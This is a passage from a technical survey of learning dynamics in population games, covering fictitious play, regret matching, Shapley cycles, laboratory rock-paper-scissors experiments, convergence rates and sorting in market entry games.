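$$\bar x_S\approx f(m)+\tfrac12f''(m)\operatorname{Var}(s)$$

Their printed formula differs because it sums one term for each action of the neighbouring group and omits the covariances between them. They justify this by saying that beliefs about *different* groups are independent, but beliefs about two actions of the same group are not, since a player who raises the probability of S has to lower that of H. In the stag hunt, the omission reduces the variance term to five ninths of its correct value.

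The following comparison was calculated for this example. All the starting beliefs have a mean of 0.3.

| Beliefs in S | Exact share on S | Closure with covariances | Closure as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Smooth, variance 0.0005 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Half 0.25, half 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Smooth, variance 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Half 0, half 0.6 | 0.50 | 3.95 | 2.31 |

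The closure works when beliefs are close together. At a variance of 0.01, one of Hu and colleagues' examples, it already overestimates the share badly, and for the widely separated beliefs it gives a probability above 1.

Hu and colleagues defend the closure by arguing that beliefs lie between 0 and 1, so higher powers of the deviations are small. However, each further derivative of *f* brings another factor of 30, the product of *β* and the payoff slope of 3. The Taylor series around 0.3 converges only for beliefs within about 0.11 of that point. Adding the third and fourth moments therefore doesn't help when many players' beliefs are further away, and can make the answer less accurate.

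They also report that, unlike the variance, the third and higher moments did not change the long-run outcome in their experiments. One can construct cases where they do. Give both groups beliefs with a mean of 0.35 and a variance of 0.09, again with *β* = 10:

- If half believe 0.05 and half believe 0.65, about 50 percent hunt stag. The pessimists' beliefs climb past 1/3, and the population ends up hunting stag.
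- If 80 percent believe 0.2 and 20 percent believe 0.95, only 21 percent hunt stag. The optimists give up before the pessimists come round, and the population ends up hunting hare.

No equation that contains only the mean and variance can distinguish these populations. The second population also shows that disagreement does not always help select the better equilibrium. If everyone in it had believed 0.35, 62 percent would have hunted stag at the start and the population would have reached the better equilibrium.

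This weakens the paper's maps of which starting beliefs lead to which equilibrium. Hu and colleagues drew them by solving the closed equation for *β* = 5 and variances of up to 0.1, and found that a larger variance enlarges the region that leads to stag hunting. Some of the starting points can't exist, because beliefs with a mean below 0.11 or above 0.89 can't have a variance of 0.1. The maps also set the initial weight *λ* to 0. Under the round-by-round rule, each record would then consist entirely of the first observation after one round, so all disagreement would vanish. Disagreement persists in the maps only because the continuous equation has *λ* + *t* + 1 in the denominator, which acts like one round's worth of extra initial weight.

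The convergence theorems do not depend on the closure. They need only the bound on how far the average response can be from the response to the average belief, which holds without it. The closure can be inaccurate in the early period, when beliefs are still far apart and the population may be choosing between equilibria.

### When players see only their own matches

In Hu and colleagues' model, everyone who watches a group sees the same average. Fudenberg and Takahashi had already studied stochastic fictitious play with finitely many players who see only the opponents they meet. They found that the players' beliefs still converge to one another when two separate populations of any size play each other.

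Agreement takes longer in this case because each player has a different sample. Suppose beliefs start with a standard deviation of 0.1, *λ* is 10 and opponents choose L half the time. After 100 rounds, the initial differences contribute a standard deviation of 0.009, while random matching contributes 0.045. Initial differences shrink like 1/*t*, but differences due to random matching shrink only like 1/√*t*.

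In a single population, the fact that players never meet themselves doesn't keep beliefs apart if the population is large enough. Fudenberg and Takahashi prove that it is large enough if its size *M* satisfies

$$M>K+1$$

where *K* is a bound on how sharply the smoothed best response reacts to beliefs. In the radio game with *β* = 7, *K* is 3.5, so five players are enough. A higher *β* requires a larger population.

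Players in smaller populations can disagree forever. With three players, the stable beliefs in L are 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73. The first player rarely expects L and so plays it 96 percent of the time, the second plays L and R equally often, and the third nearly always plays R. Each player's belief equals the average probability that the other two play L. In 1,000 simulated runs of 10,000 periods, the median gap between the highest and lowest beliefs was 0.46, as predicted, and longer runs didn't reduce it. With five or more players, the gap shrank slowly.

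Other simulations by Fudenberg and Takahashi vary how confident players are, which Hu and colleagues hold fixed by giving everyone the same *λ*. Four players earn 1 for choosing the same action, A or B. Three start with one imaginary sighting of A, and the fourth starts with a larger number of imaginary sightings of B. When that number is 3 or 4, everyone ends up choosing A. At about 15, the group is equally likely to settle on A or B. Above that, the others usually switch to B because the fourth player's beliefs change more slowly than theirs. If everyone sees every match, it takes about 30 imaginary sightings of B to make the two outcomes equally likely, because the three A players also learn from one another's matches.

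The shocks to payoffs may also differ between players, so their smoothed responses differ too. With two populations, Fudenberg and Takahashi show that beliefs still converge to one another, and that each population behaves as if all its members used one averaged response rule. In a single population, players face different mixtures of rules, so their beliefs may remain slightly different.

### Other learning rules

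Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games*, extend the variance law to smooth regret matching, in which players put their regrets into the logit formula in place of expected payoffs. A player's regret for an action is how much more, on average, that action would have earned than the player did. The variance of regrets falls as 1/*t*². Choices converge to a unique quantal response equilibrium in weighted zero-sum networks and to a connected set of such equilibria in weighted potential networks, with no star condition.

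The derivation replaces each player's own new regret with the group's average. This is inexact, because players with different strategies earn different amounts, but it does not change choices under the logit formula. A player's own earnings enter the regret for every action equally, so they cancel when actions are compared. The remaining term is how well each action would have done against past play, which a logit fictitious player also calculates. The two rules therefore lead to the same choices, apart from the effect of the starting weights.

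The paper's claim that players converge to the same strategy whatever formula turns regrets into choices is too strong. It fails for the older rule of Hart and Mas-Colell, as the paper describes it, in which players choose actions in proportion to their regrets. Suppose two groups play the radio game. In each group, half the players start with regrets of 2 for L and 1 for R, and the other half with 1 for L and 2 for R. The first half play L with probability 2/3 and the second half with probability 1/3, so L and R are equally common and earn the same. Nobody accumulates new regret, and each player's old regrets shrink by the same factor as the average covers more rounds. All regrets tend to zero, but the probabilities stay at 2/3 and 1/3. The proportional rule allows this because it is discontinuous at zero regret, whereas the logit formula is smooth there.

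Differences can also persist under Cross learning, in which a player who earns a payoff from an action becomes more likely to repeat it. On average, an operator's probability *x* of playing L changes at the rate

$$x(1-x)(u_L-u_R)$$

If half the operators play L with probability 0.1 and half with probability 0.9, operators earn the same on both channels and neither half has a reason to change. Fictitious players with these different habits would keep observing the same even split, and their beliefs would converge to it, whereas Cross learners have no beliefs that the observation could correct.

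Hu and colleagues report that differences also generally persist under Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps an estimated value for each action and, in the basic version, updates only the value of the action just taken. Players with different habits therefore learn about different actions and lack the shared observations that bring players' beliefs closer together in fictitious play.

In some models, lasting differences are necessary for the outcome. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, study players who adjust their probability of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma in the direction that raises their reward. A partner's cooperation is worth *b* to a player, and defecting gains the player *c*. Under one rule, partners stay together only if both cooperate. When an episode lasts two rounds, cooperation spreads if

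$$b\operatorname{Var}(x)>2c$$

where *x* is a player's probability of cooperating. Without variation, a new partner is no different from the old one, so there is no reward for keeping a cooperative partner. The variance of a probability can't exceed 1/4, so the condition requires *b* to be more than 8*c*, which is stricter than the 4*c* that Russell and colleagues mention. They prove that when the condition holds at the start, the population moves towards cooperation but never settles on a single strategy. In their equation for average behaviour, movement stops once the variance has fallen to 2*c*/*b*, which leaves players with permanently different probabilities of cooperating.

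## Judging whether learning converges, and what converges

Convergence can mean several things in a learning population. Five quantities are worth checking separately:

1. The mean belief.
2. Population play, meaning the share of players on each action.
3. Each player's belief.
4. Each player's action.
5. The average payoff.

Three versions of the radio game already give different answers.

| | Mean belief | Population play | Each belief | Each action | Payoff |
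|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two colliding operators | tends to 1/2 | jumps between all L and all R | tends to 1/2 | alternates | stays at 0 |
| Large population, perfect memory, no diffusion | tends to 1/2 | tends to an even split | tends to 1/2 | settles on L or R | tends to 1/2 |
| Large population, fading memory | tends to 1/2 | tends to an even split | keeps fluctuating by about 0.035 | keeps changing | tends to 1/2 |

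The mean belief can also be at the equilibrium while individual beliefs continue to differ, as with Fudenberg and Takahashi's three logit players. Most convergence theorems concern the mean belief, or assume that everyone holds the same belief, so they leave the other questions open.

### Games in which beliefs converge

Suppose everyone in a population holds the same belief *x*, and *A* is the payoff table, so that the vector *Ax* lists the expected payoffs. Exploitability is the most a player could gain by switching from the mixed strategy *x* to a best response:

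$$V(x)=\max_i\,(Ax)_i-x\cdot Ax$$

It is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

Payoffs are monotone if *z*·*Az* ≤ 0 for every vector *z* whose entries sum to zero, which is Hadikhanloo's condition written for payoffs instead of costs. When players move from one action to another under this condition, the action they join never becomes more attractive relative to the one they left. Jeng and Martins (2026), in *Learning in Large Populations With Anticipatory Payoffs*, say that early convergence results focused on potential games and contractive games, the latter being another term for games with monotone payoffs.

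Under best-response dynamics, exploitability in a monotone game falls to zero:

1. While action *i* is the best response, *x*′ = $e_i$ − *x*. The payoff of action *i* changes at rate $e_i$·*Ax*′, and the average payoff *x*·*Ax* changes at rate *x*′·*Ax* + *x*·*Ax*′.
2. Subtract the second rate from the first. Since $e_i$ − *x* is *x*′, and *x*′·*Ax* is *V*,

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=x'\cdot Ax'-V$$

3. The entries of *x*′ add up to zero, so monotonicity makes the first term zero or negative, and *V* falls at least as fast as *e*^(−*t*).
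4. When the best response changes, the old and new actions have the same payoff at that moment, so *V* doesn't jump. If players mix several best responses, the same calculation applies to the mixture.

With perfect memory, time in this equation is the logarithm of the record's total, so exploitability falls at least as fast as one over the number of observations. Benaïm and colleagues cite a 2002 result by Hofbauer and Sandholm showing that learning with smoothed responses also converges in a class of games that includes rock-paper-scissors when the prize for winning is large enough.

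Robinson's theorem covers two players with opposed interests. The duality gap *V* is the sum of their exploitabilities. In continuous time, the payoff between their two current best responses appears twice in the derivative of the gap, with opposite signs, and cancels, leaving d*V*/d*t* = −*V*. The argument for the zero-sum networks in the previous section uses the same cancellation. Robinson's own proof is for discrete rounds and works by induction, eliminating one row or column of the payoff table at a time, as Daskalakis and Pan (2014) describe it in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*.

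In a potential game, a player who switches to a better action also raises a function that all players share. Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996 that beliefs converge to Nash equilibria in these games, for any number of players and any way of breaking ties, according to *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (Panageas, Patris and colleagues, 2023). For one population with a symmetric payoff table, the potential is ½*x*·*Ax*, and it rises at exactly the rate *V* under best-response dynamics. The potential is bounded, so *V* can't stay above any positive level. The same argument works in discrete rounds. Round *t* moves the belief by about 1/*t*, which raises the potential by about *V*/*t*, minus an overshoot of order 1/*t*². The overshoots add up to a finite amount, so the potential would grow without limit if *V* stayed above a positive level.

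The radio game has monotone payoffs and is a potential game. For one population with a share *x* on L, the potential is *x*(1 − *x*), which is highest at the even split. For two operators with separate beliefs, the potential is $x_1(1-x_2)+x_2(1-x_1)$, and the even split is a saddle point, a maximum if the two shares stay equal and a minimum if they move apart. The even split is therefore stable for one population but unstable for two groups that play only each other.

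The colliding operators start exactly on the line where the two are equal, which is exceptional. Swenson and Kar (2017), in *On the Exponential Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, show that in almost every potential game, continuous-time fictitious play from almost every starting point reaches an equilibrium in which no player randomises. Swenson and Poor (2019), in *Smooth Fictitious Play in N × 2 Potential Games*, study the logit rule in potential games where each player has two actions. They prove that with little enough smoothing, play ends near such an equilibrium with probability 1.

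### Converging to a set without settling

When a game has many equilibria, beliefs can approach the set of equilibria and keep moving along it. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, gives a small example. The row player receives these payoffs from the column player:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

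In equilibrium the column player always plays column 3, and the row player can play row 1 with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. Suppose row 1 is ahead on accumulated payoffs and its frequency is inside that range. The column player chooses column 3, which gives the row player the same payoff in both rows, so row 1 stays ahead and the row player keeps playing it. The column player switches to column 2 only after the frequency of row 1 passes 3/4. This eventually puts row 2 ahead, and the frequency of row 1 falls again.

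Moon proves that in games of this kind, no tie-breaking rule can make the row player's frequencies converge to a point if the player starts without prior beliefs, the player's equilibrium strategies fill a region of positive size, each of those strategies uses every action, and no action is strictly dominated. The duality gap still tends to zero, so a test based on exploitability would show convergence even though the frequencies do not converge.

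### Rock-paper-scissors with costly losses

In 1964, Lloyd Shapley gave an example in which fictitious play never approaches the only Nash equilibrium. Benaïm and colleagues recreate the phenomenon in a single large population that plays rock-paper-scissors. Let a win earn *a*, a loss cost *b*, and a tie earn zero:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play rock | 0 | −*b* | *a* |
| Play paper | *a* | 0 | −*b* |
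| Play scissors | −*b* | *a* | 0 |

The only equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time, which earns (*a* − *b*)/3.

Suppose everyone holds the same belief, and let *M* be the expected payoff of the best response to it. While everyone plays that response, they see only that action, which earns zero against itself, so *M* moves towards zero according to *M*′ = −*M*. But the three actions' expected payoffs always average (*a* − *b*)/3, so *M* is at least (*a* − *b*)/3, with equality only at the equilibrium.

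If *a* exceeds *b*, this minimum is positive. *M* falls to this value, and beliefs arrive at the equilibrium. If *b* exceeds *a*, *M* is negative at the equilibrium but still tends to zero, so beliefs have to move away from it. They approach a triangle on which *M* is zero, now called the Shapley triangle. Benaïm and colleagues credit Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995) with the proof.

One corner of the triangle, with beliefs in the order rock, paper, scissors, is

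$$\frac{(b^2,\;a^2,\;ab)}{a^2+ab+b^2}$$

and the other two follow by rotating the entries. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the corners are (4, 1, 2)/7, (2, 4, 1)/7 and (1, 2, 4)/7. At the first, everyone switches from rock to paper. Each side of the triangle takes ln(*b*/*a*) units of time, during which a perfect-memory record grows by a factor of *b*/*a*. With *b*/*a* = 2, each run of one action is therefore as long as all the play before it, and the belief in rock keeps swinging between 1/7 and 4/7.

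Everyone plays the same action at the same time, so they tie and get a payoff of zero, which is higher than the equilibrium payoff of −1/3.

With logit responses, the equilibrium is stable if choices are noisy enough. When beliefs deviate from the centre by a small vector *z*, the logit response deviates by (*β*/3)*Az*. The table *A* rotates *z* and stretches it, with an outward part of (*b* − *a*)/2. The deviation therefore grows at the rate

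$$\frac{\beta(b-a)}{6}-1$$

and the centre is unstable when *β* exceeds 6/(*b* − *a*), which is 6 in the example. At *β* = 10, small deviations grow at a rate of 2/3. With perfect memory they take a while to show, since a tenfold increase in the deviation requires a record about 32 times as long.

### Why differences between players don't help

In the radio game, players with different records crossed the point of indifference one after another, which prevented endless collisions. Near the centre of rock-paper-scissors, differences between players also smooth the population's response, much as logit noise does. But with perfect memory this smoothing weakens. Under the drift equation, differences between records stay fixed while the records grow, so differences between beliefs shrink. If the spread acts like *β* = 3 when records total 10, it acts like *β* = 6 when they total 20 and *β* = 60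 when they total 200. For any *b* above *a*, the equivalent *β* eventually passes the threshold.

A short calculation gives the long-run behaviour. For each player, work out how much each action would have earned against everything in the player's record. Call the best action's total, minus the average of the three totals, the player's lead, and let *ℓ* be the average lead in the population. The total for a player's best action grows at the rate that action currently earns. Averaged over players, this is the population's average payoff. The average of the three totals grows at rate (*a* − *b*)/3. Subtracting gives

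$$\frac{d\ell}{dt}=\frac{b-a}{2}\sum_i\Big(\bar b_i-\tfrac13\Big)^2$$

where $\bar b_i$ is the share of players on action *i*. What happens next depends on which of the two payoffs is larger, assuming that the initial density of records is smooth:

| | Beliefs | Population play |
|---|---|---|
| *a* > *b*: *ℓ* falls | converge to 1/3 each | converges to 1/3 each |
| *a* = *b*: *ℓ* is constant | converge to 1/3 each | keeps circling, unless it starts balanced |
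| *a* < *b*: *ℓ* grows | keep circling, unless they start balanced | keeps circling, unless it starts balanced |

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where *a* = *b*, beliefs therefore converge but population play does not. A constant lead has less effect on beliefs as the record of past play grows, but it is still enough to keep exact best responders switching actions.

Random matching makes players' records differ more, but with perfect memory the differences between their beliefs shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. Fading memory keeps beliefs different permanently, which can stabilise the centre. In the extreme case, players remember only their last opponent's action and play whatever beats it. If matches come at random times, the share on paper moves towards the share on rock, the share on scissors towards the share on paper, and the share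 on rock towards the share on scissors. All three tend to 1/3, whatever *a* and *b* are. But if everyone instead sees a public announcement of what the whole population just did, players with the same short memory who start with the same action all cycle through paper, scissors and rock forever.

### The average over a cycle

Benaïm and colleagues study players who hear such announcements and gradually forget old ones. Their beliefs cycle around the Shapley triangle at a steady pace, so the average of play over time converges even though play itself does not. As forgetting slows and any noise in choices vanishes, this long-run average approaches the time average of the Shapley polygon (TASP), which weights each action by the fraction of a circuit during which players choose it. With perfect memory, the average does not converge, because the belief is the average of past play and keeps cycling.

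In the symmetric game above, the cycle spends equal time on each side of the triangle, so the TASP is the same as the Nash equilibrium. An observer who recorded only average play would conclude that the population had reached equilibrium. Benaïm and colleagues suggest that this may explain why average prices in experiments on price competition matched the mixed equilibrium while prices kept cycling.

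They also construct a game in which the two predictions are far apart by adding a fourth action, called Dumb, to a rock-paper-scissors game where a win earns 1 and a loss earns −3. Dumb earns −0.1 against each of the other three actions and 0 against itself, and the other three earn 0.1 against it. Dumb has a weight of 17/20 in the Nash equilibrium but none in the TASP, because it is never the best response once beliefs about the other three actions are sufficiently unequal.

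### Cycles in the laboratory

*Testing the TASP* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2009) studied two games with a Dumb action, one stable and one unstable. In a later paper, they describe the data as quite noisy. Average play fitted the TASP slightly better than the Nash equilibrium under the most favourable conditions, and they found no evidence of cycles.

The later experiment, reported in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013), looked for cycles directly. It had eleven sessions, each with eight people and 25 three-minute periods. Each participant played against the group's average choice, and a coloured triangle on the screen showed what every possible mixture of actions would earn.

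All three payoff tables had the Nash equilibrium (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), with a payoff of 48. In the stable table, wins earned 60, 60 and 30 more than a tie, and losses earned 12, 12 and 6 less. The first unstable table swapped the win and loss amounts. The second reversed which actions beat which, so cycles should run the other way. In the continuous treatments, people could change their mixture at any time, either instantly or gradually, taking ten seconds to go from one pure action to another. In the discrete treatments, they chose a mixture or a single action every nine seconds.

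| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nash equilibrium* | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 48 |
| *TASP, first unstable table* | 0.242 | 0.310 | 0.449 | 51.1 |
| First unstable, continuous instant | 0.247 | 0.318 | 0.435 | 49.82 |
| First unstable, continuous slow | 0.228 | 0.281 | 0.491 | 49.08 |
| First unstable, discrete mixtures | 0.225 | 0.342 | 0.433 | 49.70 |
| First unstable, discrete single actions | 0.205 | 0.337 | 0.458 | 50.71 |
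| *TASP, reversed unstable table* | 0.310 | 0.242 | 0.449 | 51.1 |
| Reversed unstable, continuous slow | 0.303 | 0.240 | 0.457 | 48.81 |
| Stable, continuous instant | 0.226 | 0.269 | 0.504 | 47.59 |
| Stable, continuous slow | 0.236 | 0.265 | 0.500 | 48.03 |
| Stable, discrete mixtures | 0.242 | 0.294 | 0.464 | 47.95 |
| Stable, discrete single actions | 0.247 | 0.320 | 0.433 | 47.57 |

The clearest support for the theory is the direction of the cycles, which ran counter-clockwise with the first unstable table and clockwise with the reversed one. The cycles were larger with the unstable tables than with the stable one. They were smaller than the Shapley triangle, which is consistent with noisy responses. But cycles persisted in the stable game too, where the theory predicts convergence to the equilibrium. Even in later periods of the continuous treatments, play stayed about 0.1 away from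 it.

The averages are weaker evidence than they look. Cason and colleagues conclude that the TASP predicts average play in the unstable games better than the Nash equilibrium does. By straight-line distance, this holds in four of the five treatments. The exception is the slow continuous treatment with the first unstable table, although they consider slow continuous adjustment the closest match to the theory. The stable game has no Shapley triangle, but its two discrete treatments also produced averages close to the TASP of the first unstable table, so something other than a Shapley cycle must be able to produce those averages. Payoffs were higher in the unstable games, as predicted, but they were nearer to 51.1 than to 48 in three treatments, not in four as the paper says.

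Cason and colleagues found no clear cycles in the discrete treatments of the stable game. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) disputes the general finding of weak or no cycles in discrete time. It corrects two mathematical mistakes in the cycle-counting method and reports significant cycles in all the discrete treatments.

The experiment also provides little evidence about memory. The screen showed participants what each action would earn against the group's current or most recent choices, so they did not need to form beliefs from a history of play. The experiment therefore tests best-response dynamics in population shares, as in Gilboa and Matsui's model, more than fictitious play.

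### How fast beliefs converge in zero-sum games

For a zero-sum game in which the players have *m* and *n* actions, Robinson's proof implies that the duality gap after *t* rounds is at most of order *t*^(−1/(*m*+*n*−2)). If each player has ten actions, halving the gap could take 2^18, or about 262,000, times as many rounds. In 1959, Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap always falls at least as fast as *t*^(−1/2), in which case halving it would take four times as many rounds.

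In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, fictitious play converges at exactly Karlin's rate. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, works out the sequence for two players who make the same choices. They play the first action once, the second three times, the third five times, the first seven times, and so on, so *n* runs take *n*² rounds. At the end of every third run, the gap is 4/(3√*t*), or 0.044 after 900 rounds.

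Continuous-time fictitious play converges faster, with a gap of order 1/*t*, a result that *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) credits to Harris. In discrete rounds, players take one step too many before they switch. Each overshoot adds to the best action's accumulated payoff, which never falls. There are about √*t* switches in *t* rounds, and dividing by *t* gives Karlin's rate.

Daskalakis and Pan found the first exception. In their game, the row player earns 1 for matching the column player's action and 0 otherwise. With *n* actions, the gap shrinks only at the rate *t*^(−1/*n*) if every tie is broken unfavourably. Their result left open a weaker form of the conjecture, in which players break ties by a fixed rule or never face any.

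Wang disproved the weaker form with a ten-action game that has no ties after the first round. The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays in one copy for about *t*^(2/3) rounds before moving to the next. The links undo earlier progress, as though each copy had been restarted. The gap falls like *t*^(−1/3).

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that the polynomial rate can be arbitrarily slow. For every whole number *k* ≥ 2, they construct a game with (*k* + 1)² − 5 actions in which the gap falls like *t*^(−1/*k*), again without ties after the first round. They checked the proof in the formal language Lean. In these games, halving the gap takes about 16 times as many rounds with 20 actions and about 256 times as many with 76. Karlin's rate holds for diagonal payoff tables with positive entries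 and for generalised rock-paper-scissors, under suitable rules for ties and starting points. Abernethy and colleagues leave open what these two kinds of game have in common and whether *n* actions can produce a rate as slow as *t*^(−*c*/*n*) for some constant *c*.

The slow convergence in these games depends on everyone taking steps at once, so it is less of a problem for the drift equation. Wang's game and those of Abernethy and colleagues are symmetric and zero-sum, so the average payoff in a randomly matched population is always zero. If memory is perfect, the accumulated payoff of a player's best action, averaged over players, then stays constant by the same calculation as for *ℓ*. If all records also have the same total, the exploitability of the mean belief is at most this constant divided by the total, so it falls like 1/*t*.

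### How long potential games can take

Potential games can be much slower in practice, even though their final approach to equilibrium is fast. Panageas and colleagues construct games in which both players always receive the same payoff. With four actions each, the table is:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
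| Row 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only equilibrium is the entry with 7. Two players who start at the entry with 1 visit every other nonzero entry first, in order of payoff. Each new action starts with no accumulated payoff, so players switch to it only after its total catches up with the old action's. If players keep their current action when there is a tie, they spend 1, 2, 7, 28, 141 and 846 rounds earning payoffs of 1 to 6, respectively, and first earn 7 in round 1,026. In the six-action version, they first reach the equilibrium after about 4.7 million rounds. Panageas and colleagues prove that with *n* actions the wait is at least of order 4^*n*((*n*/2 − 2)!)^4, however players break ties.

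This is compatible with Swenson and Kar's theorem that convergence is exponential in almost every potential game. They measure time as the logarithm of the number of rounds, so 4.7 million rounds are only about 15 units of time. The theorem also allows a constant that depends on the game and the starting point, so it puts no limit on how long the players take to get close to equilibrium.

Convergence can take even longer with more players. In *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) construct a game for *n* players with two actions each in which fictitious play takes at least 2^(*c*·2^*n*) rounds, for some positive constant *c*, to get within 1/2^*n* of an equilibrium.

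They also prove exponential lower bounds for a family of smoothed rules that includes logit responses to accumulated payoffs, so smoothing does not fix the problem in general. The bounds apply when the precision with which players respond to accumulated payoffs stays constant or falls more slowly than 1/*t*. In logit fictitious play with a fixed *β*, players respond to average payoffs, so that precision is *β*/*t*, which falls just too fast for the bounds to apply.

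## When payoffs depend on a head count: market entry games

In a market entry game, payoffs depend on the number of people who enter, and one extra entrant can turn a profit into a loss. This makes these games a hard test for an equation that follows a density instead of individual players. The radio game is an easier test because its expected payoffs depend on the share of players on each channel, so one player hardly matters in a large population.

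Each of *N* players decides whether to enter a market with capacity *c*. If *m* players enter, each entrant earns *h*(*c* − *m*), and anyone who stays out earns zero. The same payoffs can describe drivers choosing whether to use a road, or people deciding whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded.

### Many equilibria, one head count

A player who faces *k* other entrants earns *h*(*c* − *k* − 1) from entering, so entering is worthwhile only if *k* is below *c* − 1. With 100 players and a capacity of 50, the equilibria include the following:

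| Equilibrium | Who enters | Expected entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | 49 or 50 players always enter, the rest never do | 49 or 50 |
| One undecided player | 49 always enter, 50 never do, one enters with any probability | 49 to 50 |
| Symmetric mixed | Everyone enters with probability 49/99 | 49.49 |
| Asymmetric mixed (example) | 30 always enter, 30 never do, 40 enter with probability 19/39 | 49.49 |

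In the symmetric equilibrium, each player enters with probability (*c* − 1)/(*N* − 1). If *j* players always enter and *k* never do, with *j* < *c* − 1 and *k* < *N* − *c*, the others enter with probability (*c* − 1 − *j*)/(*N* − *j* − *k* − 1). When *c* is not a whole number, the number of entrants in every pure equilibrium is *c* rounded down, and any player who deviates earns less.

All these equilibria have between *c* − 1 and *c* expected entrants, so an observer can't use the average number of entrants to tell which one the players have reached. The example has about 2 × 10^29 pure equilibria, which differ only in who enters. An observer can learn more from the variation between rounds, because the number of entrants typically differs from its average by 5 in the symmetric equilibrium but never changes in a pure one.

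Researchers therefore distinguish two patterns. In aggregate learning, the average number of entrants approaches capacity. In sorting, players become habitual entrants or habitual abstainers.

### Why mixed equilibria are unstable

Duffy and Hopkins (2004) compared two learning rules in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*. In both, each player has a propensity to enter, *q*, and a higher *q* makes entry more likely. One propensity per player is enough when staying out has a payoff of zero.

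- Under reinforcement learning, a player who enters adds the payoff *h*(*c* − *m*) to *q*. A player who stays out changes nothing.
- Under stochastic fictitious play, an entrant does the same, and a player who stays out adds *h*(*c* − *m* − 1), which is what entering would have paid. The extra 1 is the player's own entry.

The second rule counts as fictitious play because payoffs are linear in the number of entrants. The average payoff that entry would have earned in past rounds therefore equals the expected payoff from entering against the average of past play.

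Duffy and Hopkins proved that when *c* is not a whole number, reinforcement learners converge to a pure equilibrium with probability 1. Stochastic fictitious players converge to a quantal response equilibrium close to a pure one, provided the logit precision *β* is high enough. The proof follows the average motion of the players' entry probabilities $y_i$, which is close to

$$\dot y_i=y_i(1-y_i)\,h\Big(c-1-\sum_{j\neq i}y_j\Big)$$

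Suppose everyone is at the symmetric equilibrium, with entry probability *p*. If all players become slightly more likely to enter, entering becomes unprofitable and they all lower their entry probability. But if Ann becomes more likely to enter and Bob less likely by the same amount, the expected number of entrants is unchanged. Ann now faces slightly fewer other entrants than before and Bob slightly more, so Ann has a reason to enter more often and Bob less often, which widens the difference between them.

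Duffy and Hopkins show that every mixed equilibrium is a saddle point of this kind. Near the symmetric one, a deviation in the total shrinks at the rate (*N* − 1)*hp*(1 − *p*), while differences between players grow at the rate *hp*(1 − *p*). With 100 players, the deviation shrinks 99 times as fast as the differences grow.

The radio game has the same force, because players never meet themselves, but it weakens as the population grows. In the entry game it does not weaken, because each additional entrant lowers every other entrant's payoff by *h* whatever the size of the population.

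### Sorting in the laboratory

Duffy and Hopkins tested these predictions on 54 students in nine sessions. In each session, six players played the same game for 100 rounds, with a capacity of 2.1. Staying out paid $8, and entering paid $10.20 for a sole entrant, $8.20 each for two and $6.20 each for three. Two players enter in a pure equilibrium, and each player enters with probability 0.22 in the symmetric equilibrium. Students received their payoffs from four randomly chosen rounds, plus $5 for attending.

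The three treatments gave players different information. In the first, players saw only their own payoffs and didn't know they were in a game with others. In the second, they knew the payoff rule and were told how many people had entered. In the third, they also saw what each person had chosen. Duffy and Hopkins measured sorting with the Gini coefficient of players' entry counts, which is zero if everyone enters equally often and 0.667 if two players make all the entries.

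| Feedback after each round | Average entrants in the last 50 rounds, by session | Gini, all rounds | Gini, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 1.54, 1.86, 2.08 | 0.443 | 0.616 |
| Number of entrants | 2.04, 2.32, 2.40 | 0.411 | 0.496 |
| Every player's choice | 2.00, 2.06, 2.22 | 0.449 | 0.650 |

With full feedback, one group reached a lasting pure equilibrium in round 54 and another in round 85. The third was in one only from round 63 to round 69. Groups in the other treatments moved toward a pure equilibrium but had not reached one by the end.

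The rise in the Gini coefficient overstates the trend, because a short window makes even identical players look unequal. Six people who all entered with probability 0.22 would have an average coefficient of roughly 0.1 over 100 rounds and 0.3 over ten. The final values are still well above 0.3. Duffy and Hopkins also compared play in each session with a pure equilibrium, but they chose that equilibrium by looking at the last ten rounds, which makes the fit in those rounds look better than it is.

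The theory roughly implies this slow sorting. At *β* = 5, the value Duffy and Hopkins use for their quantal response predictions, differences between fictitious players near the symmetric equilibrium grow like *n*^0.84, where *n* is the number of rounds. These differences therefore grow about sevenfold between rounds 10 and 100, while deviations in the total shrink like *n*^(−10).

The effect of information is harder to explain. Statistical estimates suggest that people who saw only their own payoffs responded mainly to those payoffs, as reinforcement learners would, and that people in the other treatments responded to what they would have earned by entering. But neither rule uses the identities of the entrants, so neither predicts that revealing them speeds up sorting. Some players may have entered persistently to deter others. Duffy and Hopkins found one session like this, in which three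 people competed for two places until one gave up.

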